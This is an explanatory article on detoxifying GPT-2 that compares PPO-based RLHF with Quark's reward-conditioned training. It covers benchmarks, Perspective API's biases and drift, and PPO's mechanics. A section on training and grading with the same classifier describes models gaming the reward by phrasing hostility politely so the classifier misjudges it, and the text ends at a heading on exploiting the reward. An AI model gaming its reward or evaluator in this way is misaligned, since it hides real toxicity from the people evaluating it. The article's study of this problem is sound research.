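# Reducing toxic text from language models: reinforcement learning from human feedback compared with conditioning on reward

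## Toxic text from language models and how it is measured

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that it comes next. To generate text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. In pretraining, developers feed the model a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web, and adjust it to give higher probability to the tokens that come next in those documents. The result is the base model, written p0, which nobody has yet trained to avoid toxic text. In much of the research on toxicity, the base model is GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

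Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) point out in *GeDi* that a base model imitates its training text, including the abuse in it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how much toxic text training sets contain. They used Perspective API, a classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, which gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1 based on how likely readers are to find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They found that 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training set scored 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% in the OpenWebText Corpus, an open replica of that set.

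A few per cent of toxic text in the training data is enough to make harmless prompts risky. A prompt is the beginning of a text, and the model continues it roughly as web pages with such a beginning continue, including those that become toxic. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which each of five unmodified models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to open a quotation or to break off inside a stock phrase such as "full of". GPT-2 can also produce toxic text without a prompt. In sets of 100 texts that it generated from only a start marker, the highest toxicity score averaged 0.65.

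*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports much lower toxicity in models explicitly fine-tuned against it. Clean prompts mostly produced clean replies, but toxic prompts were still highly likely to produce toxic text.

One way to reduce toxic text is to train the model to maximise a reward. The model writes continuations, a classifier or learned reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works this way, with a reward learned from human judgements. In toxicity experiments, the reward is usually one minus the toxicity score. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), normally with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. After training, the model should write non-toxic text whatever the prompt, without special instructions.

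The other approach, reward-conditioned training, keeps the language-modelling loss used in pretraining but changes the text. A label before each training text, called a reward token, indicates how high the text's reward was. Toxic text stays in the training data, and the model learns to predict it after the worst label and clean text after the best. At generation time, the user or the software puts the best label before the prompt. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) is the version that appears most prominently in comparisons with PPO. It sorts the model's own continuations into five equal groups by reward, trains on all five with their labels, and repeatedly adds new continuations generated with the best label.

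### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Gehman and colleagues built their test from OpenWebText. They cut the documents into sentences, scored each sentence for toxicity, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and split each one in half. The first half became a prompt, on average about twelve tokens long. The published dataset has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, with a toxicity score of 0.5 as the threshold.

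Because of the even sampling, about 50,000 of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more when complete, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts do. So at least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts, more than a third, must be the first halves of sentences that score as toxic in full. The non-toxic prompts are harmless to read but not a representative sample of harmless text, and a model's toxicity on them probably overstates its toxicity in everyday use.

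In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, had the model write 25 continuations of each, and scored all 250,000 with Perspective API. Lu and colleagues later followed this evaluation with the same 10,000 test prompts, and used 85,000 others for training.

The 25 continuations differ because the software draws each token at random. Under nucleus sampling at 0.9, it draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If the candidates have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, only the first two can be drawn. A slur among the excluded tokens cannot appear, so the test results depend on the sampling method as well as the model.

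A continuation counts as toxic at a score of 0.5. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) noticed that the 2020 paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its code does not. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) still applies the threshold, with the same classifier, to reasoning models on 1,200 of the toxic prompts.

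Continuations are at most 20 tokens long, or about fifteen English words. Many stop mid-sentence; one of the Quark samples ends with "There is a very clear line". This length is enough to catch a sudden slur, insult or threat, and it suits autocomplete, the application Gehman and colleagues had in mind. It is too short to show whether a model drifts into abuse over a page, builds a hateful argument in polite words, or stays coherent across paragraphs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) used 20 tokens for ordinary prompts but allowed 30 when testing for implied hate, reasoning that implied hate takes subtler phrasing.

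The classifier is also limited because it receives the continuation without its prompt. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the next word, "her", can begin a scene of sexual violence. Most of the menace comes from reading the prompt and continuation together, so the classifier can miss it when it scores the continuation alone.

### Measures of toxicity: the worst of 25

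Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. For example, if a test has two prompts whose highest-scoring continuations score 0.9 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is 0.5. Both numbers would be the same whether the other 48 continuations all scored 0.01 or scored just below their prompt's maximum.

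In the tests of Liu and colleagues, unmodified GPT-2 Large has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.527 and a toxicity probability of 0.520. The second figure means that 52% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation, so the toxic share of all output can be much lower. If each of those prompts had only one toxic continuation, 2.1% of all output would be toxic. The true share is higher than that minimum, but apparently not by much. Surana and colleagues drew one continuation per non-toxic prompt from GPT-2 Small, a closely related model, and about 4.2% scored in the toxic range.

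If each continuation independently has the same probability q of being toxic, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic is 1 − (1 − q)^25.

| Share of continuations that are toxic | Chance of at least one among 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 4% | 64% |
| 10% | 93% |

Real models fall below this curve because toxic continuations are concentrated on certain prompts. When 4.2% of continuations are toxic, the formula gives a toxicity probability of 66%, while Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for GPT-2 Small on non-toxic prompts. The two studies used different prompts and different versions of the classifier, so only the direction of the gap is informative. Because the curve bends, halving the share of toxic text from 4% to 2% lowers the toxicity probability by well under half, and most of the reduction comes when a method makes toxic text rare.

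The worst case is still worth measuring. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language model of that name, argues that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for an application. With many users, such rare outputs occur every day. Pozzobon and colleagues also report the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. This is a better measure of typical output, but the tables in *DExperts* and *Quark* unfortunately leave it out.

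### Measures of fluency, diversity and distance

A model could get a low toxicity score by answering every prompt with "Thank you", so the comparisons also report other qualities of the text.

Perplexity stands in for fluency. A separate, larger language model, here GPT-2 XL, reads each continuation and assigns a probability to each token. For a text of T tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T\right)^{-1/T}.$$

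If four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The larger model's average uncertainty is the same as if four tokens were equally likely at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. Predictable text is usually grammatical and sensible, but it can also be dull and repetitive. The published figures are averages over continuations, so a few garbled outputs with very high perplexity can raise them sharply.

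Perplexities are also hard to compare between papers. Liu and colleagues report 25.45 for GPT-2 Large. Lu and colleagues reprint the toxicity and diversity figures for that model, and the perplexities of the older detoxification methods, but give GPT-2 Large a perplexity of 11.31. Since the model is the same, the two figures must come from different calculations or different samples. A newly computed perplexity may therefore not be comparable with a reprinted one, even in the same table.

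Distinct-n measures how diverse a model's continuations of a prompt are. It is the number of different n-word sequences in the continuations divided by the total number of words. For example, the two continuations "good for her" and "good for him" contain six words, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.67. They contain three different two-word sequences, "good for", "for her" and "for him", so distinct-2 is 0.5. A model that repeats a few safe phrases gets a low score. Because distinct-n measures only wording, 25 paraphrases of the same bland idea can still score well.

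KL divergence measures how far a trained model has moved from its base. It compares two probability distributions over the next token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Suppose the base model gives "kind" and "rude" a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms,

- KL(base ‖ trained) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51
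- KL(trained ‖ base) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Identical distributions give zero in either order, but otherwise the order can matter a great deal. If training reduced the probability of "rude" to zero, KL(base ‖ trained) would be infinite, because the base model still produces that word. KL(trained ‖ base) would rise only to about 0.69. A penalty on KL(base ‖ trained) therefore discourages completely removing anything the base model might write, including toxic words, whereas a penalty on KL(trained ‖ base) stays finite when such words are removed.

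### The older methods in the result tables

Tables that compare PPO with reward-conditioned training usually carry four earlier methods as well.

- **DAPT**, domain-adaptive pretraining, continues the pretraining of the base model on text from a chosen domain, an idea from Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*; for detoxification the domain is the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, about 150,000 documents.
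- **PPLM**, from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, leaves the model's parameters alone and uses a small classifier to push its internal activations towards clean text while it generates.
- **GeDi** has a smaller model, trained on labelled clean and toxic text, estimate for each candidate token how likely it is to belong to clean text, and shifts the large model's probabilities accordingly.
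- **DExperts** raises the probability of tokens that a model fine-tuned on clean comments prefers and lowers the probability of those that a model fine-tuned on toxic comments prefers.

The results for PPLM show how much the details of the protocol matter. On non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 0.17 for PPLM, one of the best results in their paper. Liu and colleagues found 0.518, no better than using no detoxification method. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt because PPLM is slow, and the worst of 10 is on average less toxic than the worst of 25. The two teams also used different sizes of GPT-2 and different settings, so the number of samples may not explain the whole gap.

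## The classifier that supplies the reward

PPO and reward-conditioned training use the reward differently, but in toxicity experiments both usually get it from Perspective API. Errors in its scores therefore affect both methods, and often the test that compares them.

To build a toxicity classifier, developers ask people to label online comments and then train a model to predict the labels from the text. Perspective's raters choose between "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a similar classifier for their own experiments, and it shows how several people's labels become one number. Their training target for each comment, t, was the share of raters who found it toxic. They fitted the classifier's score, s, with the cross-entropy loss

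$$L = -t\log s - (1-t)\log(1-s),$$

which is lowest when s equals t. If three of ten raters object to a comment, the best score is 0.3. For a new comment, the score is a prediction of how many raters would object.

The score measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. As Welbl and colleagues point out, a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.5. A mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a veiled threat. A reward of one minus the score therefore penalises text most heavily when it is easy to recognise as rude.

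Reading the score as the probability that a text is toxic is also risky. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half clean. Suppose that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% probability of toxicity in such a dataset, or odds of 7 to 3. If a language model writes toxic text 4% of the time, the starting odds for its output are 4 to 96 instead of even. The same score then implies odds of 7/3 × 4/96, or about 0.1, which is a probability of about 9%. For this model's output, the usual threshold of 0.5 does not mark the point where a text becomes more likely to be toxic than clean.

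Hartmann and colleagues also found a mismatch between Perspective's published definition of toxicity and its labels. The definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but the rating instructions require only one of the two.

### Comment labels and human preferences

In RLHF in the strict sense, people judge the model's own output. Raters see a prompt x and two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model r so that

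$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

agrees with the raters' choices as well as possible. If the reward of y₁ is one point higher, the formula predicts that raters will prefer it 73% of the time.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, the reward came from a model based on people's preferences between summaries, and for toxicity it came from Perspective API. In most toxicity experiments, the "human feedback" likewise comes from a comment classifier. People labelled online comments earlier, but nobody rated the language model's text to produce the reward.

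Using a toxicity classifier as the reward makes the toxicity experiments a narrow test of RLHF. A preference between two summaries can reflect accuracy, coverage and coherence, whereas a toxicity score measures only one quality, so polite nonsense can earn the full reward. The preference model also receives the prompt, which Perspective normally does not. Welbl and colleagues note that Perspective was built for forum comments, not text from language models. But because the classifier is public, every research team can use the same reward, which makes training methods easier to compare.

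### Training and grading with the same classifier

When Perspective supplies both the reward and the test result, a model can improve its result by writing less toxic text or by writing text that the classifier misjudges, for example by avoiding harmless words that raise the score or by wording hostility politely. The automatic test does not distinguish between these two kinds of improvement. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, of which 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. They argue that this circular use hides the classifier's errors, because a model that has learned those errors gets a good test result.

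PPO and Quark learn from the same classifier that grades them, which gives them an advantage over methods such as GeDi and DExperts that learned from collections of labelled comments. Comparing PPO with Quark is fairer because both train on the same reward, but the method that raises the reward more may also be exploiting more of the classifier's mistakes.

Human ratings can show how much of an improvement is real. Welbl and colleagues trained language models of 1.4 billion parameters on web text, some of it filtered with Perspective, and also tried PPLM and output filtering. For each setting they chose 300 continuations, with extra ones from the high end of the toxicity scale, and had at least three people rate each. The raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect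 agreement).

On average, the human ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, so the text did become less toxic. But the highest scores were much less reliable. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In the output of the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

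As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are false alarms. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of clean ones. If 4% of a model's output is toxic, about 77% of the flagged texts are toxic. If training cuts the toxic share to 0.2%, only about 14% of them are, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Differences between two very low toxicity probabilities may therefore reflect false alarms more than toxic text.

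### Harmless text flagged and hateful text missed

Perspective's mistakes follow patterns that a language model can learn. Hartmann and colleagues describe an early evaluation in which Jigsaw itself found that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test cases for hate speech classifiers, includes harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Perspective correctly classified only 28.4% of the reclaimed slurs, 3.8% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement, and 15.6% and 18.4% of the sentences in two tests of counter-speech, in which someone objects to hate. Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech, so a few of these sentences could fairly count as rude, but that hardly explains the 96% error rate on negated hate.

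*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audits five commercial moderation services, queried in 2024, on four datasets that each contain equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Perspective's errors varied a great deal between datasets.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | implicit hate, partly machine-written | 75.4% | 1.2% |
| SBIC | implicit hate and stereotypes | 55% | 21.8% |
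| Civil Comments | longer comments, explicit hate | 20.9% | 3.3% |
| HateXplain | short posts, explicit hate | 20.6% | 42.3% |

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, whose comments average 48 words and are close to the text it was made for. A 20-token continuation is much shorter, closer in length to the posts in HateXplain, where Perspective flagged more than 40% of the harmless texts.

The ToxiGen result depends partly on the threshold. When a hateful and a harmless text are picked at random from that dataset, the hateful one has the higher score about 83% of the time. Perspective's scores therefore contain some information about implicit hate, but mostly in differences below the cut-off. A training method that uses the exact scores, or only their order, can still learn a little from these differences. Toxicity probability counts only texts above 0.5, so it doesn't reflect them.

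The 20-token limit also causes errors when it cuts off a word in the middle. Welbl and colleagues found that a fragment such as "ass" can trigger the classifier. When they used longer samples and removed the incomplete sentence at the end, the scores tended to agree better with human ratings.

### Effects on text by and about minorities

If a classifier gives high toxicity scores to harmless text about gay people, training against those scores can make a language model worse at writing about gay people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested this on GPT-2 Medium with four methods: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten outputs. For the first three, they measured the detoxified model's perplexity on non-toxic tweets.

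PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English, the paper's term for the comparison dialect, and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. With GeDi, Xu and colleagues varied the strength of detoxification. The model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of plain GPT-2, and the detoxified models did worse on prompts in African-American English. Some of the overall quality loss probably comes from training on forum comments and testing on tweets, but Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between groups to the labels. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and identity words are common in toxic comments because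 so much abuse targets minorities.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered the training data. Their strictest filter removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, leaving 22% of them. As one would hope, the model's language-modelling loss rose more on the most toxic test documents (34%) than on the least toxic ones (7%). But it also rose more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about male actors, although the unfiltered model had done equally well on both. It also rose more on African-American English than on white-aligned English.

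In the same study, Perspective scored the dialects differently even where people saw no difference. When the filtered model continued tweets in African-American English, its toxicity probability was 0.22, against 0.14 for white-aligned English. The average human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with standard errors about as large as the ratings.

A small change in loss does not rule out a large bias. Suppose an output filter lets through only one in ten texts about some group. The probability of such a text falls by at most a factor of ten, and the loss is an average over its tokens. For a text of 100 tokens, the increase is at most

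$$\frac{\ln 10}{100} \approx 0.023$$

per token, about 1% of the unfiltered model's loss of 2.4. The group has nearly disappeared from the output, and the usual measure of model quality has barely moved. Welbl and colleagues prove the general form of this bound and warn against relying on loss alone.

Neither paper tested PPO or Quark. Xu and colleagues expected the same kind of bias in models that generate text after a control label, which include reward-conditioned models. PPO seems likely to produce it too, because the reward favours avoiding the same words and dialects. The standard toxicity, perplexity and diversity figures don't measure how large the effect is for either method.

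Later versions of the classifier may have reduced the problem. Pozzobon and colleagues compared scores from 2020 and 2023 and found that prompts containing words such as "black" and "white" were prominent among those that changed from toxic to non-toxic. *Lost in Moderation* ranks Perspective among the better services for text about Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people, but finds that moderation services in general flag too much speech related to Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Welbl and colleagues thought the trade-off might be avoidable with less biased classifiers.

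### Score drift

Jigsaw retrains Perspective from time to time, so the same text can receive different scores in different years. It does not announce every update, and users cannot request an older version.

In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. This is a 46% decrease, although the paper reports 49%. Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

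The most extreme changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for the beginning of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several of the prompts newly classified as toxic contain obscene compound words that the older version had missed. The newer scores may well be more accurate, but a fair comparison needs scores from the same version.

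Three models with both an old and a newer score show how large the effect can be.

| Model | Earlier expected maximum toxicity | Later expected maximum toxicity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 (published 2021) | 0.385 (published 2025) | −27% |
| Quark | 0.196 (published 2022) | 0.148 (scored late 2023) | −24% |
| UDDIA | 0.332 (published 2022) | 0.236 (scored 2023) | −29% |

UDDIA adjusts a model during generation, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it only a few months after publication. The Quark figures come from Abadal Lloret and colleagues, who retested the released model without retraining it. Its toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.018. With 10,000 prompts, random sampling could shift the expected maximum toxicity by perhaps 0.01, so chance cannot explain a fall of 0.048.

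Drift affects some methods more than others, so reducing all the old scores by a quarter would not correct them. After rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods, and DAPT looked less toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place on the share of toxic continuations.

Drift favours new methods when authors copy older results into their tables. Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that their method, which conditions on reward labels written in words, reduces toxicity by 62% compared with PPO. That figure compares their score of 0.082, measured in 2023, with a PPO score of 0.218 from 2022. Compared with the rescored Quark model, the reduction is 45%, which is still large.

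A more visible case is the table in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026). It lists toxicity scores of 0.385 for plain GPT-2 Large, 0.428 for DAPT and 0.520 for PPLM, as if both detoxification methods had made the model more toxic. Most of the rows also appear in an earlier paper from the same group, *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025). According to its appendix, the scores for DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts were copied from Liu and colleagues (2021), and those for PPO and Quark from Lu and colleagues (2022). In the 2021 paper, GPT-2 Large scored 0.527, above both DAPT and PPLM. Its perplexity is almost the same in the 2021 and 2025 papers (25.45 and 25.57), which suggests that its toxicity score fell because of a change in the classifier rather than in the text.

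The mixture also affects the main claims of these two papers. Both describe ways of steering GPT-2 during generation. Their best expected maximum toxicities, 0.163 and 0.152, are lower than Quark's old score of 0.196 but slightly higher than its 2023 score of 0.148. Drift affects the comparison of PPO with Quark much less, because Lu and colleagues tested both for the same paper.

### Replication after Perspective API closes

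According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with migration. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore old continuations on Perspective's scale or fairly compare a new method with the results in existing tables. Exactly repeating the PPO and Quark training will also be impossible, because both methods need scores for text that the model writes during training.

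Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains the scores and identifiers but not the texts. Developers can use it to compare new classifiers with Perspective, but not to score new continuations.

The closest open replacement is Detoxify, a classifier trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of it, which would prevent unannounced changes in scoring. It relies on the same concept of toxicity as Perspective and probably makes many of the same errors. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. Training a model with Detoxify's scores and evaluating it with a classifier from the same family would remove only part of the circularity.

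Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights are also open, instead judge text by a description of harmful content that the user writes in the prompt. This makes the definition explicit, but two studies with different prompts may measure different things. OpenAI's moderation service is free but closed, and the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. Researchers comparing PPO with reward-conditioned training could follow this advice by scoring new continuations from both methods with one fixed classifier, different from the one that supplied the reward. They could also have people rate a sample that includes the highest-scoring continuations.

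## Maximising the reward with PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI developed PPO for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues adapted it to GPT-2 Large and added a KL penalty (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The PPO baseline that Lu and colleagues compared with Quark follows the same design.

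### One training step

Training starts from two copies of the base model. The policy, $p_\theta$, has parameters θ that change during training, while the reference model, $p_0$, stays fixed. The policy reads a prompt x and writes a continuation y of T tokens. The software stores the probability the policy gave each token, and $p_{\text{old}}$ denotes the policy as it was when it wrote y. The classifier then scores the continuation for toxicity, and the reward r(x, y) is one minus that score.

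Next, the software subtracts the KL penalty. The penalised reward for the token at position t is

$$R_t = \mathbb{1}[t=T]\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position t, and $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, so the classifier contributes to the reward only at the last token. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum of the logarithms, averaged over the policy's own continuations, is KL(trained ‖ base). Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the output varied, coherent and on topic, and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is reliable.

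A reward of 0.8 may be excellent after a hostile prompt and poor after the first line of a recipe. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value network, to read the text so far and predict the reward still to come. If $V_t$ is its prediction just before token t, then

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1},$$

with V and A equal to zero after the last token. The quantity $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse things look after the token than before it. $A_t$, the advantage, also includes later surprises. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards and is usually 1 for language models, while λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later surprises count towards earlier tokens.

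Finally, the software changes the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative ones less probable. It compares the policy's current probability for each token with the stored one,

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

and maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

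The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, there is no further gain from making a good token more than 20% more probable, or a bad one more than 20% less probable, within one batch. The software also adjusts the value network to reduce its squared prediction error. After a few passes over the batch, the software discards the continuations and samples new ones.

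Clipping made a large difference in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, because training left the policy much worse than random on one task. Language-model projects still commonly use ε = 0.2.

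### A worked update

Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour is" and the policy continues with "such an idiot", three tokens with a toxicity score of 0.9. The reward is 0.1. Let β = 0.1, γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.2. Earlier training has halved the probability of "idiot".

| Token | Policy's probability | Base model's probability | R | V | δ | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| such | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.58 |
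| an | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.10 | −0.51 |
| idiot | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.6 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The last R is 0.1 − 0.1 × log(0.10/0.20) ≈ 0.17. The "penalty" is a small bonus here because the policy already uses the word less than the base model does. If the probability fell to 0.01, the bonus would grow to 0.30. This growing bonus makes it harder for training to remove a word altogether.

For the token "idiot", ρ starts at 1 and the objective is −0.43. If the policy lowers the token's probability from 0.10 to 0.09, ρ falls to 0.9 and the objective rises to about −0.39. At a probability of 0.07, the unclipped value would be 0.7 × −0.43 ≈ −0.30, but the clipped value is 0.8 × −0.43 ≈ −0.34, and the formula takes the lower of the two. Reducing the probability below 0.08 therefore doesn't raise the objective any further. If changes to other tokens raised the probability of "idiot" to 0.13,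 the objective would be the unclipped value, 1.3 × −0.43 ≈ −0.56, and the next pass would lower the probability again.

Clipping slows each update but does not limit the total change, because $p_{\text{old}}$ is updated with every batch. Ten successive reductions of 20% would lower the probability of "idiot" from 10% to about 1%. Only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the base model throughout training.

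The most negative advantage estimate in the table is for "such", two tokens before the insult. Other continuations that start with "such" end politely, and if the value network is accurate, the advantage of "such" averages −0.1 over many samples. An estimate from a single continuation is very noisy, which is one reason PPO needs so many continuations.

### Memory and settings

A PPO run needs up to four networks:

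- the policy, which changes during training;
- the value network, which also changes;
- the reference model, which supplies the base probabilities for the KL penalty;
- the reward model, which scores the finished text.

In toxicity experiments with Perspective API, the reward model runs on Google's servers, so only three networks need local memory. The value network is often as large as the policy, and Lu and colleagues object that such additional models often double the number of parameters to train. A smaller value network can also work. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Large to be less toxic using a value network initialised from the smallest GPT-2, because a larger one did not fit on their hardware.

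The table gives the main settings from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), a careful replication of OpenAI's early work on summaries.

| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β | pull towards the reference model | 0.05 |
| ε | clipping of the probability ratio | 0.2 |
| γ | weight of later rewards | 1 |
| λ | share of later surprises in the advantage | 0.95 |
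| Learning rate | size of each parameter change | 0.000003 |
| Batch size | continuations per batch | 512 |
| Passes | times the software reuses a batch | 4 |
| Episodes | continuations in the whole run | 1,000,000 |

For toxicity, Wu and colleagues searched over three values each of the learning rate, β, λ and the number of continuations sampled, which makes 81 combinations. One run took about 22 hours on two A100 graphics processors. If every combination took that long, the full search would take about 74 days on the same hardware, and they searched the same ranges for two kinds of reward. A higher β gave lower perplexity but higher toxicity, so the choice of β largely determines how a PPO model trades fluency against low toxicity.

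Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the base model. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per step, to keep the divergence near a target.

This sensitivity matters for the published comparison of PPO with Quark. Lu and colleagues list Quark's settings and the ranges they searched, but their appendix gives no settings for the PPO baseline. They also did not run enough seeds to form confidence intervals. It is therefore hard to tell whether their baseline is close to the best PPO can do.

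### How much implementation details matter

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that affect the result, several missing from the usual formulas. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using four random seeds for each size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

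Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same model gives the same token different probabilities on two passes. The ratio ρ then differs from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty partly measures noise. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off.

The summarisation reward model was trained to score summaries only at the end-of-text token, and its values at other tokens are meaningless and almost always negative. If the policy never generates that token, the summary has no valid score, so the software assigns −1. Perspective API can score any text, so toxicity experiments that use it avoid this problem.

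Some choices change the output without clearly making it better or worse. Dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation made summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the difference in preference largely disappeared. Two teams could both report using PPO but get different results because of one line of code.

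Good replication reduces the need for tuning. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every training stage and model size, without searching for the best value. But two of their PPO runs on the smallest model still failed badly, and the failures were not visible in the reward.

### Exploiting the reward

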